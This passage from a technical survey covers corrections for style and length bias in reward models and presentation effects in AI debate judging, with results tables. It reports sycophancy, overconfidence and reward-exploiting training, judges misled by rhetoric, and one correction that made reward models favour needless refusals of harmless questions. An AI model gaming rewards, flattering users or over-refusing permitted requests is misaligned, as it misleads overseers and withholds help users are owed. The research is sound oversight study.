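Here dμ lists the desired changes in the benchmark losses, χ<sup>†</sup> is the pseudo-inverse that converts them into changes in the data, and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues chose dμ = (2, −1, −2), aiming to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on normal and hard ones. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 5.3% of pairs whose weights were negative.

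They applied this to 74,508 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They also tried a finer target with separate losses for five kinds of prompt. The results are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
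| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

Accuracy on matched-style pairs barely changed with either target. This is better evidence than the older controls offer that a reward model can rely less on style and still recognise correct content. On chat prompts, the easy and hard scores became almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, while the normal score was 74.3%. The model therefore no longer favoured one style on average on these prompts, but differences in style still made it less accurate.

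The averages hide a serious failure on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the right response is to answer. With the three-part target, accuracy on these questions fell from 92.2% to 75.4% on matched-style pairs and from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy ones. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal lost to an answer at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, although they taught the model not to refuse needlessly. Restoring their weights to 1 undid about two thirds of the damage and kept the improvement on hard comparisons. Few other studies can identify the examples behind an over-adjustment.

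The weights correct for more than length. Their correlation with the difference in word count is only −0.23, and a reweighting based on length alone overshot the target and did much more harm on RewardBench 2. Without recalculation, the weights also raised the hard scores of Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters by 16.0 and 13.6 points. The gain on a Llama model was 2.8 points.

The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither result comes from a fully independent test. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

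### When the correction moves the bias

A reward model may pass all these tests and still train a language model badly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens, in which a developer removes the reward for one presentation feature and training then exploits a correlated one.

The mechanism follows from the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which maximises the reward minus β times a measure of distance from the starting model. The best solution is:

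$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training makes answers more likely if they score well and were already likely, and it makes any features those answers share more common. In a simple case, the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with weights g. Training then shifts the average features by Σg/β.

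Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 1 and a confident tone a weight of 0.5, with both features in standard deviations and β = 1. The developer removes the reward for length. What happens to confidence depends on how it goes with length in the starting model's answers:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in confidence with the length reward | Shift after removing it |
|---|---|---|
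| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

In the first row, longer answers contain more caveats, so the reward for length counteracted the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for length makes the trained model more confident, and penalizing length would make it more confident still. The bias can move this way only if the reward model still rewards the other feature, or something linked to it, and that feature is correlated with length in the answers the model writes.

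Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on Llama 3.2 3B, using a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models for 600 steps at each setting:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
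| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in the model's own words | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Most of the overconfidence comes from the fall in accuracy, since stated confidence rose by only 0.04. The model may have lost accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer, which would be a direct effect of brevity more than a shift to another bias. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

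The evidence that a length penalty increases sycophancy is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0) after controlling for the model and the post, perhaps because tactful criticism takes more words. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy. However, when the models gave a simple verdict instead, length had no reliable association with taking the poster's side. In the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the models gave in to a user's opinion.

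### What tests on fixed answers cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of a correction by what happens to the model trained with it:

| Quality of the trained model's answers | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

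A change in either direction counts in the right-hand column, so a correction that also happened to reduce overconfidence would land there too.

They then prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and over-correction. They construct four starting models and keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same. Every benchmark result is therefore identical, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of each answer, but training leads to four different outcomes. As the confidence example shows, the outcome depends on correlations in the starting model's own answers, and a fixed test set does not contain those answers.

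The theorem applies to accuracy on RM-Bench, including the normal score, and so to the main evidence for patterning. It shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are, so it does not make such scores worthless. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the later performance of trained models, against 0.21 for the older RewardBench, but they used only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest language model.

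They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, among them Singhal and colleagues' controls and Park and colleagues' length term. For two corrections applied after training, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 improved the trained model's answers, but too few other features were tracked to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 were not tested for their effect on the quality of a trained model's answers, and none of the 30 was tested for its effect on confidence in those answers.

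Lamparth and colleagues propose that anyone claiming to have removed a bias should:

- use the corrected reward model to train a language model briefly, or to pick the best of several answers, and measure the quality of the results
- report changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever feature the correction targets
- report the spread of the rewards before and after, because doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving β but leaves accuracy on pairs unchanged
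- repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families

They prove that measuring quality and every relevant spurious feature in the trained models' answers is enough to tell the outcomes apart. In practice, a developer can measure only the features on a list, and a bias may move to an unlisted one. Measuring quality is harder still, because developers train reward models mainly for requests that, unlike trivia questions, have no answer key. Developers would therefore need people to judge the new answers, and presentation can sway those people too.

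## Correcting the scores of a trained reward model

Many developers use reward models that someone else trained, so they cannot rebalance the preference data or add a term to the loss. They can still correct the scores, or edit the network that produces them, without retraining the model.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

The cheapest correction needs only a batch of answers with their lengths and rewards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the reward for an answer x is the sum of two parts:

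$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell)$$

r* is the reward the answer deserves, and b is a bonus that depends only on its length ℓ, counted in characters. They estimate the bonus from the average reward of answers of about the same length, using locally weighted regression. For each answer, the method works as follows:

1. Take the answers closest to it in length. By default this is a third of the batch, but for small batches it can be as much as nine tenths.
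2. Weight each one by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance of the farthest answer included.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted rewards and read off its value at the answer's own length.
4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards lie far from the fitted curve.

The values from the third step form a smooth curve, r̂(ℓ). Unlike AlpacaEval's tanh term, the method does not fix the shape of the curve in advance. The corrected reward is r − r̂(ℓ), and the answer with the higher corrected reward wins. Correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

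Here is an example with two answers to the same question:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 500 | 1,500 |
| Reward | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Average reward at that length | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The long answer has the higher reward, but the short one is further above the average reward for its length, so the correction reverses their order.

That reversal is right only if long answers are, on average, no better than short ones. Huang and colleagues assume that the expected difference in the rewards two answers deserve is zero, whatever their lengths, and ODIN is based on a similar assumption. Suppose that answers of 1,500 characters in this batch deserve 0.6 more than answers of 500. Then only half of the 1.2 difference between the two averages is bias. Subtracting that half leaves the long answer ahead by 0.3, so the full correction puts the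 wrong answer ahead.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and then applying the regression produced an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. The regression alone gained 2.93 points and the penalty alone 2.18. It is not clear why the combination does better, because a locally fitted line should absorb a linear penalty and leave the same remainders.

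RewardBench is also a favourable test for any method that lowers the scores of long answers. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on the benchmark, and 90% in the harder of its two chat categories. The assumption that length and quality are unrelated is therefore false on this benchmark, but the error improves the method's results. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bonus, which makes a reward model prefer short answers, raised the gain from 2.93 to 3.14 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from the benchmark's preference for short answers.

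The training experiments are better evidence. Huang and colleagues used corrected rewards to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. In one of the four combinations of language model and reward model, answers to AlpacaEval's prompts averaged 2,404 characters after training on the original rewards and 1,867 after training on the corrected ones. Training lowered that model's average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original rewards, but only to 61.9 with the corrected ones. The average score also fell less with the correction in the other three combinations. A plain length penalty did almost as well on these tests, and slightly better in one combination.

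### An audit on code with known correctness

Subtracting a fitted length curve is a simple form of residualization. A fuller form predicts the score from several presentation features and subtracts the prediction. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) test what this correction achieves when the right answer is known. They divide the answers into five groups and correct each group with a linear regression fitted to the other four, so no answer's own score influences its correction.

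Their main experiment uses 353 short Python problems and an OpenAssistant reward model from 2023. Every problem has four solutions:

- a correct one with no comments
- a buggy one with no comments, made by changing one element of the correct code
- commented versions of both, which behave exactly like the originals

Weon and Kang ran each problem's unit tests on all four solutions, so "correct" means that the code passes the tests. One problem asks for the cubes of a list of numbers, and the buggy code computes fourth powers. The reward model gave the commented buggy version −0.955 and the plain correct version −0.984, so the buggy code ranked higher. After residualization, the buggy version scored −1.556 and the correct version scored higher, at −1.424.

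The table shows the results over all the problems:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Lead of correct over buggy code, neither commented | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Lead of correct over buggy code, both commented | +0.087 | +0.084 |
| Terse correct code beats commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
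| Commented correct code beats terse buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

The correction reduced the effect of comments by about 0.12 on both kinds of code. The remaining effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide (−0.110 to 0.031 for correct code), so Weon and Kang describe the effect as attenuated rather than removed.

The rise from 50.7% to 58.6% was largely offset by a 6.5-point fall in the last row, where the correct code had the comments. The average of the two rows rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The correction made the reward model fairer between commented and plain code, as it should, but hardly any better at recognising which code works.

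The correctness margins barely moved because of how Weon and Kang built the test. Right and wrong solutions have comments equally often, so the regression cannot attribute a reward for correctness to comments. Two solutions in the same format also have nearly the same presentation features, so the correction subtracts nearly the same amount from both and barely changes the difference between them. The stable margins therefore confirm that the design worked, but they do not show that residualization would preserve quality in ordinary data, where presentation is not balanced across good and bad responses.

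Correcting for length alone made matters worse. The uncorrected reward model lowered the score for a single bare comment line, by 0.23 on correct code and 0.20 on buggy code, but raised it for docstrings, the descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. The length-only correction shrank the penalties for bare comments but increased the bonus for docstring-style comments from 0.08 to 0.62 on correct code and from 0.15 to 0.68 on buggy code. Both changes raise scores, so the regression had apparently estimated that longer code scores lower overall and added reward for every extra character. Docstrings gained the most because they add the most text. Nonlinear length corrections did not remove all four effects either. The fuller correction did better because its features include the type of comment as well as the amount of text.

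Even the fuller correction did not transfer to other kinds of edit. Weon and Kang applied it to three styles of commenting not used to fit it. It overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and enlarged the effect of the third. Fitting it on two styles together worsened the results on the remaining two. A likely reason is that the reward model responds differently to each style, so coefficients estimated from one predict the wrong response to another. A developer would have to repeat the experiment for every style of answer the model will score.

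### When the style cue carries information

Weon and Kang then unbalanced the sample, keeping the same code but selecting it so that correct solutions were increasingly the commented ones. The three LLM judges were good at recognising correct code and showed no detectable overall preference for comments. When every correct solution had comments and every buggy one had none, residualization made the judges' scores favour correct code 27 to 33 percentage points less often, although their uncorrected performance had not changed. The share of score variation that format could predict rose from zero to as much as 71%, which an analyst could easily mistake for a severe bias.

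The same loss appears in data that nobody deliberately arranged. Weon and Kang used SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, to test a small model that scores how relevant each sentence of a passage is to a question. The right sentence is the one containing the answer an annotator marked. They measured agreement as the chance that a right sentence scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. To find the sentences where surface cues mislead, they trained a second predictor on cues such as length and words shared with the question, and collected the sentences it misclassified.

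| Dataset | Agreement where surface cues mislead | Agreement on all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.706 → 0.882 | 0.932 → 0.836 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 0.807 → 0.863 | 0.951 → 0.867 |
| Natural Questions | 0.402 → 0.658 | 0.783 → 0.717 |

On SQuAD, every step was fixed before any relevance scores were calculated, and most of the gain remained with other annotators' labels (0.155, against 0.176 with the original labels). The gain is therefore reproducible, as is the overall loss. The corrected scores also ranked the sentences within each question less well.

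The loss occurs because words that a sentence shares with the question are partly a superficial cue and partly evidence that the sentence is relevant, and residualization subtracts both. For example, a sentence that answers "When did the bridge open?" usually mentions the bridge.

The gain is partly built into the first column's definition. That column contains only right sentences that look wrong on the surface and wrong sentences that look right, so subtracting the surface prediction pushes both in the correct direction, even if the original score never relied on surface cues. In a simulation of a score that ignored surface cues, the correction raised agreement on these misleading cases from 0.903 to 0.987 but lowered overall agreement from 0.973 to 0.748. A developer can't apply the correction only where it helps, because finding the misleading cases requires knowing the right answers.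 Developers can select sentences by their surface prediction without labels, but among SQuAD sentences that the surface predictor rated as likely answers, agreement fell from 0.912 to 0.812.

These results explain why a score uncorrelated with style need not be more valid. A random number is also uncorrelated with style. Whether the correction helps depends on whether the part it removes was bias, which can't be determined from the correlation after the correction. In another simulation, the score was a mixture of quality, style and noise, and residualization removed its correlation with style equally well whether quality and style were unrelated or had a correlation of 0.8. It raised agreement with quality from 0.783 to 0.951 when they were unrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when they were correlated.

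Corrected scores can still contain style information even when their correlation with style is zero. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a flexible model could recover the surface predictor's output better from the corrected scores than from the original scores (0.827 against 0.581, where 0.5 is chance). The linear correction had turned a simple pattern into a more complicated one.

Weon and Kang recommend using a residualized score alongside the raw score to diagnose problems, and always reporting the overall loss with any gain. Their evidence comes mostly from small, older scoring models. In four tests of recent LLM judges, the measured surface features predicted at most 3% of the variation in scores, so a linear correction would have removed little.

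### Switching off neurons

A regression on the final score adjusts the reward model's output without using its internal activations. Several newer methods edit those activations to try to separate style from quality before the network combines them into one number.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) present CIRM, a method that targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they correlate each neuron's activation with each feature and select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activations of those neurons with their median values. This is intended to estimate a direct effect, with these neurons as the mediator.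 The edited neurons make up less than 2% of the network and are mostly in its early layers.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with the length regression on RM-Bench, whose easy pairs give the better style to the right answer and whose hard pairs give it to the wrong one. The figures are percentage accuracies for two reward models:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
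| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

They count the fall in easy accuracy as a drawback of the length regression and credit CIRM with avoiding it. But a reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on easy, matched-style and hard pairs. The regression brought GRM close to this, though accuracy on matched-style pairs fell by 1.3 points. CIRM avoids the trade-off mainly because it changes very little. It narrowed GRM's gap between easy and hard pairs only from 41 points to 39, and FsfairX's gap grew slightly.

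The regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate when the right answer was the plainer one. This may be because the regression pools answers to different prompts. If reward rises faster with length across prompts than among answers to the same prompt, the pooled curve subtracts too much from the rewards of long answers.

CIRM also leaves the preference for paragraphs in place. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer has fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for GRM and 0.7 for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different features interfere with one another. The way CIRM chooses neurons also does not separate padding from completeness, since a neuron that responds to thorough answers will also correlate with length.

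Even so, the small edits seem to have helped in training. For a Llama 3 model trained on GRM's choices, adding CIRM raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% and the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, while answer length stayed almost the same. CIRM raised the length-controlled rate in all four combinations of reward model and language model, and the raw rate in three. The length regression lowered the raw rate in three of the four.

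### Removing a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a single direction from the reward model's last hidden state, the list of numbers h from which the final layer calculates the reward. To find the direction for length, they took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model write wordier versions, which averaged 477 words against 171. The average hidden state of the wordy solutions minus that of the concise ones, scaled to length 1, is the probe p. The correction subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

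$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the correction removes that part entirely. Because the pairs resemble paired rendering, the probe should capture less of the difference between good and bad answers than a correlation computed on ordinary data would.

Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models chose correct solutions over incorrect ones as often when the correct solution was wordy as when it was not. An older OpenAssistant model favoured wordiness. Several newer models, which their developers had trained to resist length bias, instead chose concise wrong answers over wordy correct ones. A length penalty would make these models worse. Removing a direction weakens a preference for either wordiness or concision, and it narrowed the gap in both cases.

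Another probe targets expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. The correction reduced both effects. A third probe, for the position of an answer in a list of options, clearly helped three of the five models.

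With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no worse than the original, but their test allows a loss of up to five points, which is as large as the spread among the top five models on that leaderboard.

They also let each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, which is closer to how developers use it. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers rose for four of the five reward models. The probe did better than Huang and colleagues' regression on both measures, which supports the concern about pooling prompts. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the AlpacaEval test, they built a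 new probe from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so this correction may also need refitting for each kind of task.

Removing a direction can also remove real information. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it got right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the model's preference for higher confidence and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half as much left it at 0.35. How much to remove depends on how closely the model's preference for confidence already matched correctness, so a developer needs labelled answers to choose the amount.

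The method worked poorly on two biases, sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, it still favored agreement with a user who suggested a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. For writing style, rewards had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude with how typical an answer was of certain models. Fein and colleagues think this preference is too entangled with content, and varies too much between prompts, for a single direction to capture.

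### BiasReducer

CIRM and the probes need someone to decide which biases to correct. BiasReducer makes part of that decision automatically. It also acts after training: Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave every weight of the reward model fixed except w, the weights of the final linear layer, which gives the reward w·h plus a constant. The preparation is more demanding than a regression, because they first train a separate small network on 53,678 labelled preference pairs. The method has three steps:

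1. The small network learns to measure seven attributes from the hidden state: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Rewritten answers that raise or lower most of these attributes help to tie each measurement to the right one.
2. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues calculate the direction C in which the hidden state changes along with it, and prepare an edit to the final layer. They choose the edit strength λ that changes the rewards most without costing more than two points of accuracy on held-out preferences.
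3. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with each one and by how much its edit would change the rewards. They then apply either the top edit or a combination of up to four. This step uses the answers and their rewards but no preference labels.

The edit is:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With λ = 1, the reward no longer has any linear relation to the measured attribute in the data used to fit the edit, and a larger λ reverses the relation. If the final layer is linear, Fein and colleagues' projection is the same kind of edit, because subtracting (p·h)p from the hidden state gives the same reward as subtracting (w·p)p from the weights. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and choose the strength.

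The table gives the average accuracy of five reward models, in per cent. The fine-tuning column shows the better of two methods that train the reward models further on extra data.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs only | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
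| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs of answers in LMArena's 2025 data release. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown formatting, but the voter chose the shorter one. The voter's choice counts as the better answer. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial features, including length, an authoritative tone and sentiment.

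The first two benchmarks contain only pairs in which style and the preferred answer conflict. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, so a higher score there may mean that a reward model has stopped rewarding length or that it has started to penalise it. Some of the gains come from overcorrection. For one Qwen reward model, an edit for length raised accuracy from 22.9% to 26.9% with λ = 1, and to 39.3% with the higher λ that BiasReducer selected. But averaged over the five models, λ = 1 gave 12.6 of the 15.7 points gained by a single edit. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on easy or matched-style pairs, which would show whether the edited models still reward useful detail.

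Their training experiment is more informative. They trained two small language models with the original and the edited version of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated answers to 100 new prompts, with instructions not to reward length or formatting:

| Language model | Training reward | Quality, 1–10 | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
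| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward produced shorter answers without lowering Claude's quality ratings, so if it discouraged useful detail, the loss was too small to affect those ratings. With 100 prompts, the differences in sycophancy amount to only a few answers. Claude also labelled unsupported confidence, but the published tables omit those labels and so cannot rule out reward bias substitution from length to overconfidence.

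## Presentation effects in debate judging

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debates judged by people. Developers could train the debaters on the verdicts, much as they train chatbots on preferences. The proposal depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for flaws.

Adjusting for presentation is harder in debate judging than in an arena because debaters are supposed to persuade, and both good evidence and a confident tone can win a verdict. Evidence also takes up space, so a side with three good reasons will usually speak for longer than a side with two. Subtracting the estimated effect of length therefore removes some of the credit for the third reason. But when the correct answer is known, researchers can measure whether an adjustment makes the verdicts more accurate.

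### Estimating content and style together

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of content and style in debates between people. They collected 118 Oxford-style debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which panels of experts argue for or against a motion. The live audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

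Their model divides each debate into topics, about 14 on average, and gives every topic a hidden strength for each side, either strong or weak. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, the execution of innocent people might be strong for the abolitionists and weak for their opponents. The model also counts linguistic features such as pronouns, emotional words, hedges and questions. Each feature has a general weight, plus separate weights for strong and weak topics. The score for the side proposing the motion is:

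$$f_{\text{pro}} = \max_{h}\; w \cdot \big[\Phi_{\text{pro}}(h) - \Phi_{\text{con}}(h)\big]$$

Φ is the list of feature counts for a side, w the list of weights and h an assignment of strengths to topics. The opposing side's score reverses the subtraction. Each side is scored using the assignment of strengths that suits it best, and the model predicts that the side with the higher score wins.

The model correctly predicted the winners of 87 of the 118 debates (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for a classifier that used the same linguistic features without hidden strengths. The 73.7% is the best result from eight versions of the model with different starting values and constraints. The worst version predicted 80 winners (67.8%), only two more than the classifier.

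Even if the improvement is real, the hidden strength still mixes content with style. The model hasn't seen a new debate's topics before, so it infers their strength largely from how people talk about them. Strong topics go with "we", words of sadness and disgust, and concrete language, while weak ones go with "you" and joyful words. If audiences simply like speakers who say "we", the model can label those speakers' topics strong and attribute their wins to content.

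Strength is based on changes in audience opinion, not on truth, so a popular but misleading argument would count as strong. A motion such as admitting 100,000 Syrian refugees also has no known correct answer to check against.

Three annotators who did not know the results provided some independent support. Among the topics they found coherent, they rated 44.4% as strong for the winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers. But they agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They read the arguments in the speakers' own words, so style may have influenced their ratings too.

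### Controls built into the debate

Studies of debates between language models have mostly tried to keep presentation equal during the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports experiments in which the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other the most tempting wrong answer. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time and an LLM judge 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

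Khan and colleagues found early on that debaters won more often when they revised their arguments after criticism, but the revisions also made the arguments longer, and they could not tell which change mattered. They held a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose with length, consistent with the preference for length in ordinary LLM judging. Khan and colleagues interpret the rise as a preference for long arguments over shorter, more truthful ones, but longer arguments also have room for more evidence, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

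In the main experiments, debaters were asked for 100-word arguments, and arguments under 70 or over 150 words were rejected. Three rounds of two arguments each therefore came to at most 900 words. As with the fixed-length news summaries, the limit removes most of the difference in length without a regression, but a debater whose case needs more explanation may have to leave some of it out.

The debaters wrote each round at the same time, without seeing the opponent's latest argument. Khan and colleagues could therefore swap the two sides in the transcript and keep the exchange coherent, so they had the LLM judges decide every debate in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when the swap reversed its verdict. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that using both orders had little effect on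 accuracy across nine tasks. The findings are compatible because a preference for one position can change many individual verdicts without changing average accuracy, if the correct answer appears equally often in each position.

Khan and colleagues' third control was to verify quotations. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could quote but not argue. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side, presumably because a debater can describe a passage misleadingly but cannot change its text. Khan and colleagues still allowed both arguments and quotations because this is more natural for human readers.

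The remaining mistakes seem to have come more from content than style. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

Checking quotations also requires a source text. Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly beat direct answering when only the debaters had an article containing the answer. In mathematics, logic and other tasks without such an article, the advantage was small or absent. The judges' disadvantage was also different in those tasks, because they had the same information as the debaters and lacked only the debaters' skill.

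### The advantage of speaking last

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to favour the side that speaks last in a debate. They used written debates from debate.org, a website where users argued with one another and an audience voted for the winner. To test for the bias, they balanced the sample so that the side speaking last had won half of the debates.

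The table shows the percentage of GPT-3.5's verdicts for the side supporting the motion ("Pro"), calculated from the published counts. The judge's instructions name the two sides differently in each row.

| Names for Pro and Con | Pro speaks last | Con speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61 | 33 |
| P and C | 62 | 29 |
| 1 and −1 | 37 | 11 |
| Pro and Con | 65 | 37 |

Speaking last raises Pro's share of wins by 26 to 34 percentage points, whichever names the sides are given. Pro wins far less often when the sides are called 1 and −1, but the names are the same in both columns, so they cannot explain the difference between the columns. The order of the options cannot explain it either, because Pro was always listed first.

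The audience preferred the last speaker in only half of these debates, so GPT-3.5 favored the closing side much more than the audience did. A closing speech may still deserve some extra weight if it answers a point that nobody else answered.

When each debater replies to the previous speech, a researcher cannot correct for speaking order by swapping the speeches afterwards, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it rebuts. The researcher has to run the debate again with the other side opening. The two debates will then contain different arguments, and it takes many debates to average out the differences.

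### Training debaters to win

Developers who train debaters on verdicts reward whatever persuades the judge, including empty rhetoric. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, argue that a cheap tactic should not raise accuracy if it works equally well for true and false claims. Their argument can be written in the notation of style control:

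$$\text{log-odds of a correct verdict} = \tau + \gamma\,(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{false}})$$

Here τ is the advantage that the evidence gives the true side, s is how much each debater uses the tactic, and γ is the tactic's effect on the judge. If two copies of one model use the tactic equally, the difference in s is zero and only τ remains. A rise in accuracy after training therefore suggests that τ has risen.

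Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by having it debate itself about short stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer, and training used no information about which answer was correct. The model's win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% to 67%. When copies of the model debated each other, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

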